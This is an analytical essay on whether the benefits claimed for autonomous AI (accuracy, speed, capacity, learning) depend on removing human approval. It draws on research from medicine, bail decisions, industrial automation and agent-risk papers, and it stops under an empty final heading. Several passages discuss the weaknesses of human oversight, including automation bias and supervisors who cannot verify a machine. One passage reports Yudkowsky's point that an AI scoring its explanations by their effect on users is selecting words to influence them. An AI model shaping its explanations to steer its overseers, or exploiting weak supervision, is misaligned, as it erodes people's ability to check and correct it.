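# Which claimed benefits of AI autonomy require removing the human

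## What removing the human means, and how to test whether a benefit depends on it

A carmaker can connect the same crash sensor and software to a warning chime or to the brakes. The chime leaves the driver to decide whether to brake, while automatic braking slows the car without waiting for the driver. Both designs benefit from detecting the obstacle early, but only automatic braking saves the time a driver takes to react.

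Hospitals, banks, network operators and armed forces all have to decide whether to let artificial intelligence (AI) systems act alone. Advocates cite six kinds of benefit: better accuracy, faster response, fewer accidents, more work at lower cost, service for people who cannot reach a qualified professional, and operation when the communications link to a person has failed. Some of these benefits come from the information the system provides and would remain if a person still made the decision, while others exist only because nobody has to approve the action.

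### Autonomy as authority

Autonomy here means the authority to carry out an action without a person approving it, so even a very capable system can have none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by describing one AI agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks, at different levels of autonomy. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and the same assignment, which is to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At higher levels, the agent plans and does the work and consults the user about preferences, until at the highest level the user can only watch.

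An AI can also have some kinds of authority without others. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes authority to execute a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks without an outside trigger, and to reorganise who works with whom. For example, a coding agent may be allowed to run the tests a programmer requested but not to start anything else.

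Other writers link autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) on which higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI approaches general, human-like competence. A system that finishes a long task unaided has shown autonomy in this sense. If autonomy instead means authority, the system has shown only capability, and its success doesn't establish whether requiring a person's approval at the end would have had any drawback.

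Many experienced users of Claude Code, a widely used programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, have stopped approving each action but kept the power to interrupt the agent. It asks for approval of every action by default, and users can switch that off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that capability alone does not explain it.

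### The range from advice to no human role

Engineers have divided this range into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Five designs cover most of the disputes about AI, and a bank's fraud detector can illustrate all five.

| Design | Who does what | The fraud detector |
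|---|---|---|
| Advisory design, or decision support | The system informs or recommends; a person decides and acts | Flags a payment to an analyst, who may block it |
| Approval design | The system prepares an action and carries it out only after a person says yes | Prepares a block and waits for the analyst's click |
| Veto window | The system acts after a set delay unless a person stops it | Blocks the payment in ten minutes unless the analyst objects |
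| Limits set in advance | A person fixes the conditions beforehand; the system acts alone within them | Blocks any payment above a set sum to a new recipient |
| No human role | The system chooses and acts, with no person's approval, veto or prior limits | Blocks payments by criteria it has derived itself |

Advisory and approval designs require a person to do something before the system's recommendation takes effect. Under a veto window, the system acts unless a person objects, so an absent analyst has the same effect as one who agrees. With limits set in advance, a person chooses what kind of case the system may act on, and the system can then act on those cases without further approval.

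Real products mix these designs. Feng and colleagues' framework, for example, includes an arrangement in which an agent takes most steps freely but stops for permission in risk scenarios its owner has specified. Human involvement also varies with task complexity. On Anthropic's public programming interface, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

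### Where accuracy comes from

A single scale can't show that a machine does nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in "A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation", therefore divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the car, radar measures the distance to the obstacle, software estimates the time to impact, the driver or the software decides to brake, and the brakes engage. A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the decision and the braking to the driver.

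Most claimed gains in accuracy arise while the system is gathering and analysing information. A model that finds a tumour a radiologist would have missed does so before anybody chooses a treatment. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a similar distinction in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They interpret recent progress in AI as better prediction, and use "judgment" to mean working out what each possible outcome would be worth. A better forecast of whether a tumour will grow does not determine how much discomfort a patient should accept to have it removed.

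An accuracy gain that arises at an early stage may not survive, because a radiologist can dismiss a correct alert or accept a false one. The four stages cannot be used to predict how often that happens, and models of this kind have a poor record of prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that such models may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and that the models' predictions have diverged from practice. The stages are useful for locating a claimed benefit, but an experiment is needed to test whether it survives a human decision.

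### The matched comparison

Demonstrations of autonomous systems often compare the system with a person working without it. This changes both the information available and who makes the final decision. If an AI diagnoses more accurately than unaided doctors, doctors who see its output might ignore it and gain nothing, or they might match or outperform the AI. The comparison can't distinguish between these outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit depends on removing the doctor.

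A matched comparison holds the model and its inputs fixed and changes only who has the final say. Together with a score for the person working alone, it splits the AI's advantage into two parts:

AI alone − person alone = (person with AI − person alone) + (AI alone − person with AI)

The first bracket is the gain from the AI's information when a person still decides. The second is the additional gain or loss from removing the person. The score must measure the claimed benefit: correct decisions for accuracy, time until action for speed, and cases handled per hour of staff time for capacity. A doctor who rereads every scan may preserve all of a model's accuracy but lose most of the time savings.

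However, the person's behaviour can change even when the model stays the same. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses an organisation that can give the final say to an employee or to an AI. The AI identifies the best option with probability *E*. The employee chooses how hard to search, and whichever of the two lacks the final say can still report what it has found. Let *b* be the employee's reward when the organisation picks the employee's own favourite option, and *β* the fraction of that reward the employee still gets from the option that suits the organisation best. A successful search is worth (1 − *Eβ*)*b* to an employee who has the final say and (1 − *E*)*b* to one who does not. Because *β* is at most 1, the employee searches at least as hard with the final say as without it.

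This result is theoretical and not based on data, but it affects how to run the test. If experimenters record people's decisions while they are in charge, and then assume they will be just as diligent as a backstop to an autonomous system, they will overrate the backstop. In the model, an AI can also have the final say without discarding what people know, because the employee's findings still count whenever the AI finds nothing.

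### The share of the gain kept

One number condenses the three scores:

Share of the gain kept = (person with AI − person alone) ÷ (AI alone − person alone)

In an invented test on 100 scans that each contain a tumour, radiologists alone find 80 of the tumours, the AI alone finds 90, and radiologists who see the AI's output find 88. Keeping the radiologists in charge therefore preserves 8 of the 10 extra detections, or 80% of the AI's advantage, and removing them would raise the total by two. A share above 100% would mean that a person and an AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. A negative share would mean that the AI's advice made the radiologists worse.

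These readings hold only if the AI is better than the person. Suppose the AI alone had found 70 tumours, and its advice had lowered the radiologists' count from 80 to 78. The formula gives −2 ÷ −10, or 20%, which looks like a modest benefit even though the radiologists found two fewer tumours. If the AI had instead found 81, a difference of one tumour in the assisted score would change the share by 100 percentage points. Anyone reporting the ratio should always give the three raw scores too.

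In a randomised trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, an AI did worse than the judge. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. The AI was a scoring formula that recommended one or the other based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed some 1,900 hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not change. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

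The bail trial also shows that researchers cannot always compare scores directly. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise, so part of every error rate is missing. Because the trial randomly selected which hearings included the recommendation, the missing part is the same on average with and without it, and cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. It does not cancel in a comparison with the formula acting alone, which would have released different people, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for that comparison. Medicine has the same difficulty when only the patients whom doctors chose to test receive a confirmed diagnosis.

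A high share is weak evidence that the person is contributing anything. A radiologist who accepts every AI suggestion gets the same score as the AI, a share of 100%, but catches none of its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors both when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably.

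### The time budget

For claims about speed, the question is whether a person can act soon enough. The time budget is the time between the moment someone or something can detect a threat or opportunity and the last moment at which acting still helps. A person can decide only if

time to detect + time to inform the person + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget

Automatic action eliminates the time spent informing a person and reduces the time spent deciding to almost nothing. It does not extend the sensor's range or strengthen the brakes, and a faster detector helps as much when a person makes the decision as when a machine does.

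Industrial safety engineers already apply this reasoning. If a plant has perhaps 10 seconds before harm occurs, relying on an operator is impractical and the plant needs an automatic safety function, according to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*. With more time, regulators accept people as part of the protection. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive credits a basic alarm and the operator's response to it with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on fires at power plants calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. The commission also looks for enough time to finish them before the fire has consequences. Timed trials matter because people vary, and an average reaction time within the limit is not enough if a third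 of operators take twice as long.

A separate problem often causes the delay in informing a person. If an alert arrives at midnight and waits until the office opens, the delay comes from staffing, and a night shift would remove it. If a drone has lost its radio link, the time to inform its operator has no upper limit, so the inequality fails however quickly the operator thinks.

When the inequality fails, nobody can approve the action at the moment it is due. A person may still be able to make the choice. Latency forces people to delegate the choice itself to a machine only under three conditions, all of which must hold:

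1. The person cannot fit. Detection, informing, deciding and acting take longer than the time budget, even with a good alarm and a person on duty.
2. Nobody can take the decision in advance. If engineers can state beforehand when the car should brake, the system applies their decision at machine speed. That fails where the right choice depends on facts that emerge only at the moment of action and that no rule written earlier could cover.
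3. Nobody can move the deadline. A longer following distance, for example, gives a driver more time to brake.

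## The case for removing the human

Advocates of autonomous AI argue that taking people out of decisions reduces latency. They also argue that people overrule a system's good decisions, that a system improves when it can act, that people are expensive and often unavailable, and that people are bad at supervising machines. Each argument supports a different benefit, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

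### Overruling a better judge

The claim that experts should defer to a formula is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1954) compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines them by the same rule every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

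In "Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment", Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) explained why formulas tend to predict better than experts. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert's answer shifts with fatigue and recent experience. Experts also seldom learn how their forecasts turned out, so they have little chance to correct the weight they give each fact. Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies in "Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction" and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average, though the two methods were close in many of the studies. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies that favoured the expert at no more than 5%.

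Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible forecaster would drop the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, anyone can verify it, and it will almost certainly keep the professor at home. Clinicians usually depart from a formula for weaker reasons, such as an impression from an interview or a theory about the patient's motives. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and introduce more errors than they correct.

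A little algebra shows why this matters more as machines improve. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that a reviewer repairs, and *f* the share of the machine's correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. If all errors cost the same, review improves accuracy only when

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make an excellent one worse. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer can spoil up to about one in 18 correct decisions without increasing the total number of errors. If the machine is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the limit is about one in 2,000. Some errors do more harm than others, however, so a doctor who occasionally catches a missed heart attack may be worth keeping even if they also order some needless tests.

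The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel makes the same point about doctors in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, he argues, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make the full argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA. It covers five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They predict that AI alone will probably give better care on these tasks than doctors working either alone or with AI, and that a doctor who stays to correct the AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

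Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises two arguments that doctors would make a good system worse. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI.

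Much of the essay's evidence compares AI with doctors who did not have it. For example, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists who reviewed 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Like Meehl's original comparisons, these are not matched, so the case for removal depends on experiments that also scored people working with the AI. The main evidence of this kind is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person lowered performance where the AI alone was better than the person alone.

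The essay also draws on chess, whose history Gwern Branwen tells in more detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, players added value by choosing among the machine's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The precedent is strong for tasks like chess, where the computer has every relevant fact because all of them are on the board. Chess therefore has no "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't. Medicine does, because a doctor may notice something about a patient that nobody entered in the record.

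The JAMA essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that its claim "remains unproven" for that reason. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), it also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but newer models have since replaced those in the essay's own evidence too. Better models probably widen AI's lead over unaided doctors, but a wider lead would not show how well doctors will use the better advice.

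At least three of the four authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary-care company that would benefit directly if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's involvement. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in health care.

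This whole argument is about accuracy and any safety that follows from it. It would be refuted if matched comparisons in live care showed that doctors with the final say do at least as well as the AI alone, or if records of overrides showed that doctors prevent more harm than they cause.

### Acting as a way of getting better

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. Google Maps, for instance, ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

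Branwen replies that a tool would be less intelligent as well as slower, because acting helps a system learn. An agent can always choose to just report, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The more specific claim is that a learner needs fewer examples when it chooses them itself. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of 1,000 attempts. A learner that picks each temperature can start at the midpoint and halve the range with every test, so it needs only about ten. On simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to bring the error down to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

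Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Systems do better when they can choose which part of an input to study, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which settings to use. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human Go games and reached professional strength. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games.

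These examples show that choosing improves learning, but few of them involve authority over anything outside the computer. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and then advise a person who places the stones. The engineer could approve each of the ten temperature tests and still avoid the other 990. Requiring approval would remove the benefit only where learning takes a very large number of actions in the world. A robot arm that learns to grip by trial and error is one case, since nobody could sensibly approve each movement. Even then, a person could set limits on the workspace and force beforehand and let the arm practise within them.

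Branwen also claims that competition will favour agents whatever anyone prefers. Customers want to arrive without driving and investors want profits, so a firm that sells only advice will lose to one that delivers the result. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift, but expects the pressure to remain. Eric Drexler predicted the opposite in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), arguing that narrow tools would win economically.

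Even if Branwen is right about the market, adoption would not prove that agents make better decisions, because, as Branwen says, a firm may replace a person with an AI that is much cheaper or faster but inferior in many other respects. The argument from learning is about accuracy. Researchers could test it by training a system with every freedom Branwen describes, then comparing how well it does on similar tasks when it acts alone and when it advises people. If it did no better alone, the benefit would come from how it learned.

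### What a person costs

An organisation can have good reason to remove even a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Branwen explains why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person's step takes a share *p* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times as fast. For example, if an hour's job includes six minutes of human review, automating the rest can make it at most ten times as fast. As the machine gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing it brings a larger speedup.

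People may also be hard to find. Branwen notes that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. In medicine, Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care, in which a doctor adjusts it. The trial shows how much patients can gain from frequent adjustment. But the AI and standard care differed both in who decided the dose and in how often it was reviewed, so the trial does not show how much of the gain would have remained if a clinician had approved each change the same day.

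Some of a clinician's cost comes from law and payment rules rather than from the work. As epocrates points out, reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician, and regulation and liability rules are based on the assumption that a person is supervising. These rules can keep a doctor involved even where the doctor doesn't improve accuracy. They can also make someone answerable for the result, which is valuable in itself.

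The claimed benefits here are speed, capacity and access, which an AI can provide without being better than a person. Advocates of removing the human need to show that the time and money saved outweigh the harm from errors a reviewer would have caught. Their argument also fails if an extra shift or a faster approval process would deliver most of the same gain. A fair test would count the cases handled correctly per hour and record the harm done by the rest, because a count of all cases handled would miss the errors.

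### Supervision as the weakest arrangement

When organisations doubt a machine, many let it run and ask a person to watch it. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that nobody can do this job well. She was writing about industrial plants, where an automatic controller runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

She wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When an operator has to take over, the process is probably behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual, yet the operator has had little practice. Operators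 who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has no time to do this.

The hardest problem is checking the machine's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because the computer can take in more information and decide faster than the operator, so the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. If the plant chose the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

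A supervisor who can't control the system may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the machine's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Elish finds the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

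Three Mile Island can also support the case for removing human operators. A journalist who covered the accident said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. But the automatic system had not worked perfectly before they intervened. A valve had jammed, and workers had mistakenly left other valves closed, which blocked the backup water supply. The operators made a serious mistake with bad information, so the accident is at least as good an argument for better instruments as for removing the operators.

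Governments still rely on people to supervise algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, protect an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, or require the official's involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green found that people usually either defer to the algorithm or override it in the wrong cases. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Human review is still the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

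Green describes two failures. An official who overrides in the wrong cases lowers accuracy, as Meehl would expect. One who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged but wastes a salary and gives false assurance. Green also reports a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff caught many of the errors made by a tool that scored families' risk. More results like that, especially from systems that seldom fail, would undermine the claim that people cannot supervise. That claim concerns safety and accountability, and it applies to people as supervisors, not to human judgment in general.

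Weak supervision is not by itself a reason to remove the human rather than the AI. A hospital that finds its doctors cannot supervise an AI could solve the problem by letting the AI act alone, or by withdrawing it and returning the work to the doctors. To choose, the hospital needs to know whether the AI alone does better than the doctors alone, and studies of bored or deskilled supervisors cannot show that.

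Green, Elish and Bainbridge do not treat removing the human as the automatic remedy. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before adopting it. Elish is concerned with who bears responsibility. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. For slower processes, she was interested in keeping operators in control and having computers advise them, though she warned that people react more slowly when following advice. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

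## The case for keeping a person in the decision

Bainbridge proposed a division of work in which computers advise and people decide. Other writers have since proposed the same division for doctors, users of software agents, and machines far more intelligent than any operator. They argue partly from what people know and partly from what could go wrong when nobody can refuse.

### Information without authority

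Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) developed the tool proposal while criticizing a research institute that was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent machine safe goals. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the design. He thought the institute had neglected the tool as a safer option.

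Karnofsky's argument depends on how programmers build software. If a program calculates the best action as a separate step, programmers can replace the instruction to carry it out with one to summarise the calculation, including the likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. This doesn't make the calculation less intelligent. Branwen replied that acting makes a system more intelligent, but that is about how the calculation becomes good. In Karnofsky's proposal, a tool that needed more data would output an explanation of what to collect and why. Programmers could also give the tool some authority by dropping human review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

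Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess program that recommends a pawn move can justify it only with a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring understandable plans also creates a problem, because a program that scores explanations by their effect on the user is already selecting words to influence that user. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally gives advice and leaves the action to a person. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking, because asking would take more effort than a person's input is worth.

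Yudkowsky's examples count most against the value of human approval when people must accept or reject a plan as a whole. But chemists who can't follow the reasoning behind a protein's design can still make a small amount and test it before any patient takes it.

A more general reply is that an adviser whose advice people always follow is in effect making the decisions. If a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation, patients get the same treatment the AI would have given them acting alone, only later. The doctors can still refuse, but that protects patients only if somebody can recognise when to do so. A low refusal rate doesn't show whether anyone can, since a doctor who checks a good system carefully and one who clicks through without reading will both agree with it nearly every time. Planting some wrong recommendations would tell them apart. Yudkowsky tried to work out exactly what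 people gain by approving a machine's suggestions, and wrote that he hadn't made much progress.

### Automation and control together

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) rejects the assumption in Sheridan and Verplank's scale that every increase in automation is a loss of human control. It puts the two on separate axes, so a system can have high levels of both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the photographer frames the picture and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

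Shneiderman's most useful example is pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could choose doses from body sensors, but the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels. A patient who squeezes a trigger supplies that information, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses helps prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, uses machine learning to choose the dose, and has a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

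People in these examples have control because they choose the goal, see what the machine is doing and can correct it. They do not approve each action. A lift passenger picks the floor and leaves the doors and motor to the machine. The examples therefore support setting limits in advance at least as well as they support requiring a person to approve each action.

Shneiderman also accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons must act too quickly for a person to intervene. He warns against too much human control as well as too little, and praises interlocks that stop pilots from reversing the engines' thrust before the plane is on the ground. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers relied on a single sensor, left the automatic system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. This left pilots with little control,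 whatever their formal authority. Speed can also leave people with little control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies Shneiderman's framework to trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react.

Shneiderman supports the framework with examples rather than measurements, and he calls for objective measures of control. He also leaves two of Bainbridge's problems unresolved, loss of skill and declining vigilance.

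### What a clinician adds

Within days of the JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues, the American Medical Association released a framework that keeps doctors central to care. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the association accepts that individual tasks will change but treats human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of AI as lasting duties. John Whyte, its chief executive, doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

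The best case for keeping a person in the decision is that the person may know things the system doesn't and can be held responsible for the result. A doctor may notice something the record omits, such as a patient's obvious dread of a treatment they have agreed to. If the treatment goes wrong, the patient can question the doctor, and a regulator can discipline the doctor.

None of this shows that the doctor should have the final say on every task. Emanuel and colleagues make a claim about five tasks, while the AMA describes a whole profession, so both could be right. A doctor might be indispensable in the consultation and still introduce errors when adjusting a dose. A doctor can also enter observations for the AI to use without having the final say, much like the employee who reports findings in Athey and colleagues' model. Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep a person, but only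 if that person can affect the result. Otherwise the doctor becomes the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. The AMA also has an interest in keeping doctors in the decision, since its members' work is at stake.

Evidence on human connection is mixed. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, cites a review of 15 studies in which patients rated empathy in written conversations. Chatbots scored higher than clinicians in all but two. Because the studies compared only text, they provide little evidence of how patients would rate a doctor at the bedside.

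Topol's evidence on accuracy comes from clinicians who used AI. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women having mammograms, radiologists with AI found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. Across 40 randomised trials of colonoscopy, AI support increased the detection of polyps and similar growths by more than 20%. In a trial covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who could consult an AI made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

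These results show that patients can gain a lot from AI while a clinician still decides. But the trials report no score for the AI acting alone, so they are not matched comparisons of AI with and without a clinician.

Topol also expects AI to save doctors time by writing notes, scheduling tests and handling billing. Software can do all of this while doctors still make the clinical decisions. Studies have found that automated note-taking saves time and reduces burnout, though Topol fears that administrators will use that time to book more patients. The saved time would help people who cannot see a doctor at all only if it went to extra appointments, which is the use Topol wants to prevent.

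He expects AI to produce full reports on medical images for supervising physicians to review, and he does not oppose automation in general. He worries more about systems that deal directly with patients without enough clinical oversight, and notes that nobody yet has objective data on whether giving patients direct access to them does more good than harm.

### Risk and authority

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk rises as people give up more control to an AI agent. It describes five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second the model chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code. At the first four levels, developers determine which functions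 exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security breach that nobody foresaw.

Errors also have more serious effects at higher levels of autonomy. A false statement on a screen may mislead a reader, but a model that selects tools can turn it into a wrong action, and a multi-step agent can build further actions on that one. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A reviewer who checked the work every ten steps and noticed an early mistake could stop it from spoiling the rest.

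Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, using product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They found that some benefits, especially efficiency and help for users, can grow with autonomy, but they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their method identifies how harm can occur but not how often it does, so it can't show how steeply risk rises with autonomy. It also concentrates on risks from the machine. Automatic brakes, unlike a warning chime, can stop a car when they shouldn't, but they can also prevent crashes the driver would have caused, so total risk may fall even as the machine's share of it grows.

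The paper's strongest example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. When one mistake could start a nuclear war, review can be worthwhile even if it almost never changes the outcome. The people on duty had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, which many reviewers lack.

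The proposed ban is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It covers "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those that write and execute code beyond limits set by their developers. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. The ban would not cover a fraud detector that blocks payments under fixed rules, even if nobody approved each block.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also reserve "fully autonomous" for an extreme case, a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They consider the argument that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant, deprive them of a sense of worth and reduce their own autonomy. These are real harms, but they do not refute the claim about speed.

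Adewumi and colleagues consider the view that earlier industrial revolutions succeeded when societies paired labour-saving machines with measures such as social insurance, and they interpret this pairing as support for human oversight. However, social insurance compensates displaced workers without requiring anyone to supervise the machines. Adewumi and colleagues argue more directly that oversight is humane even where full automation would be profitable, because it gives workers time to learn new skills.

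They also warn that users increasingly accept AI output without thinking critically about it, and conclude that somebody responsible should check it. But the person who checks may develop the same habit, which would weaken this remedy.

### An adviser without goals

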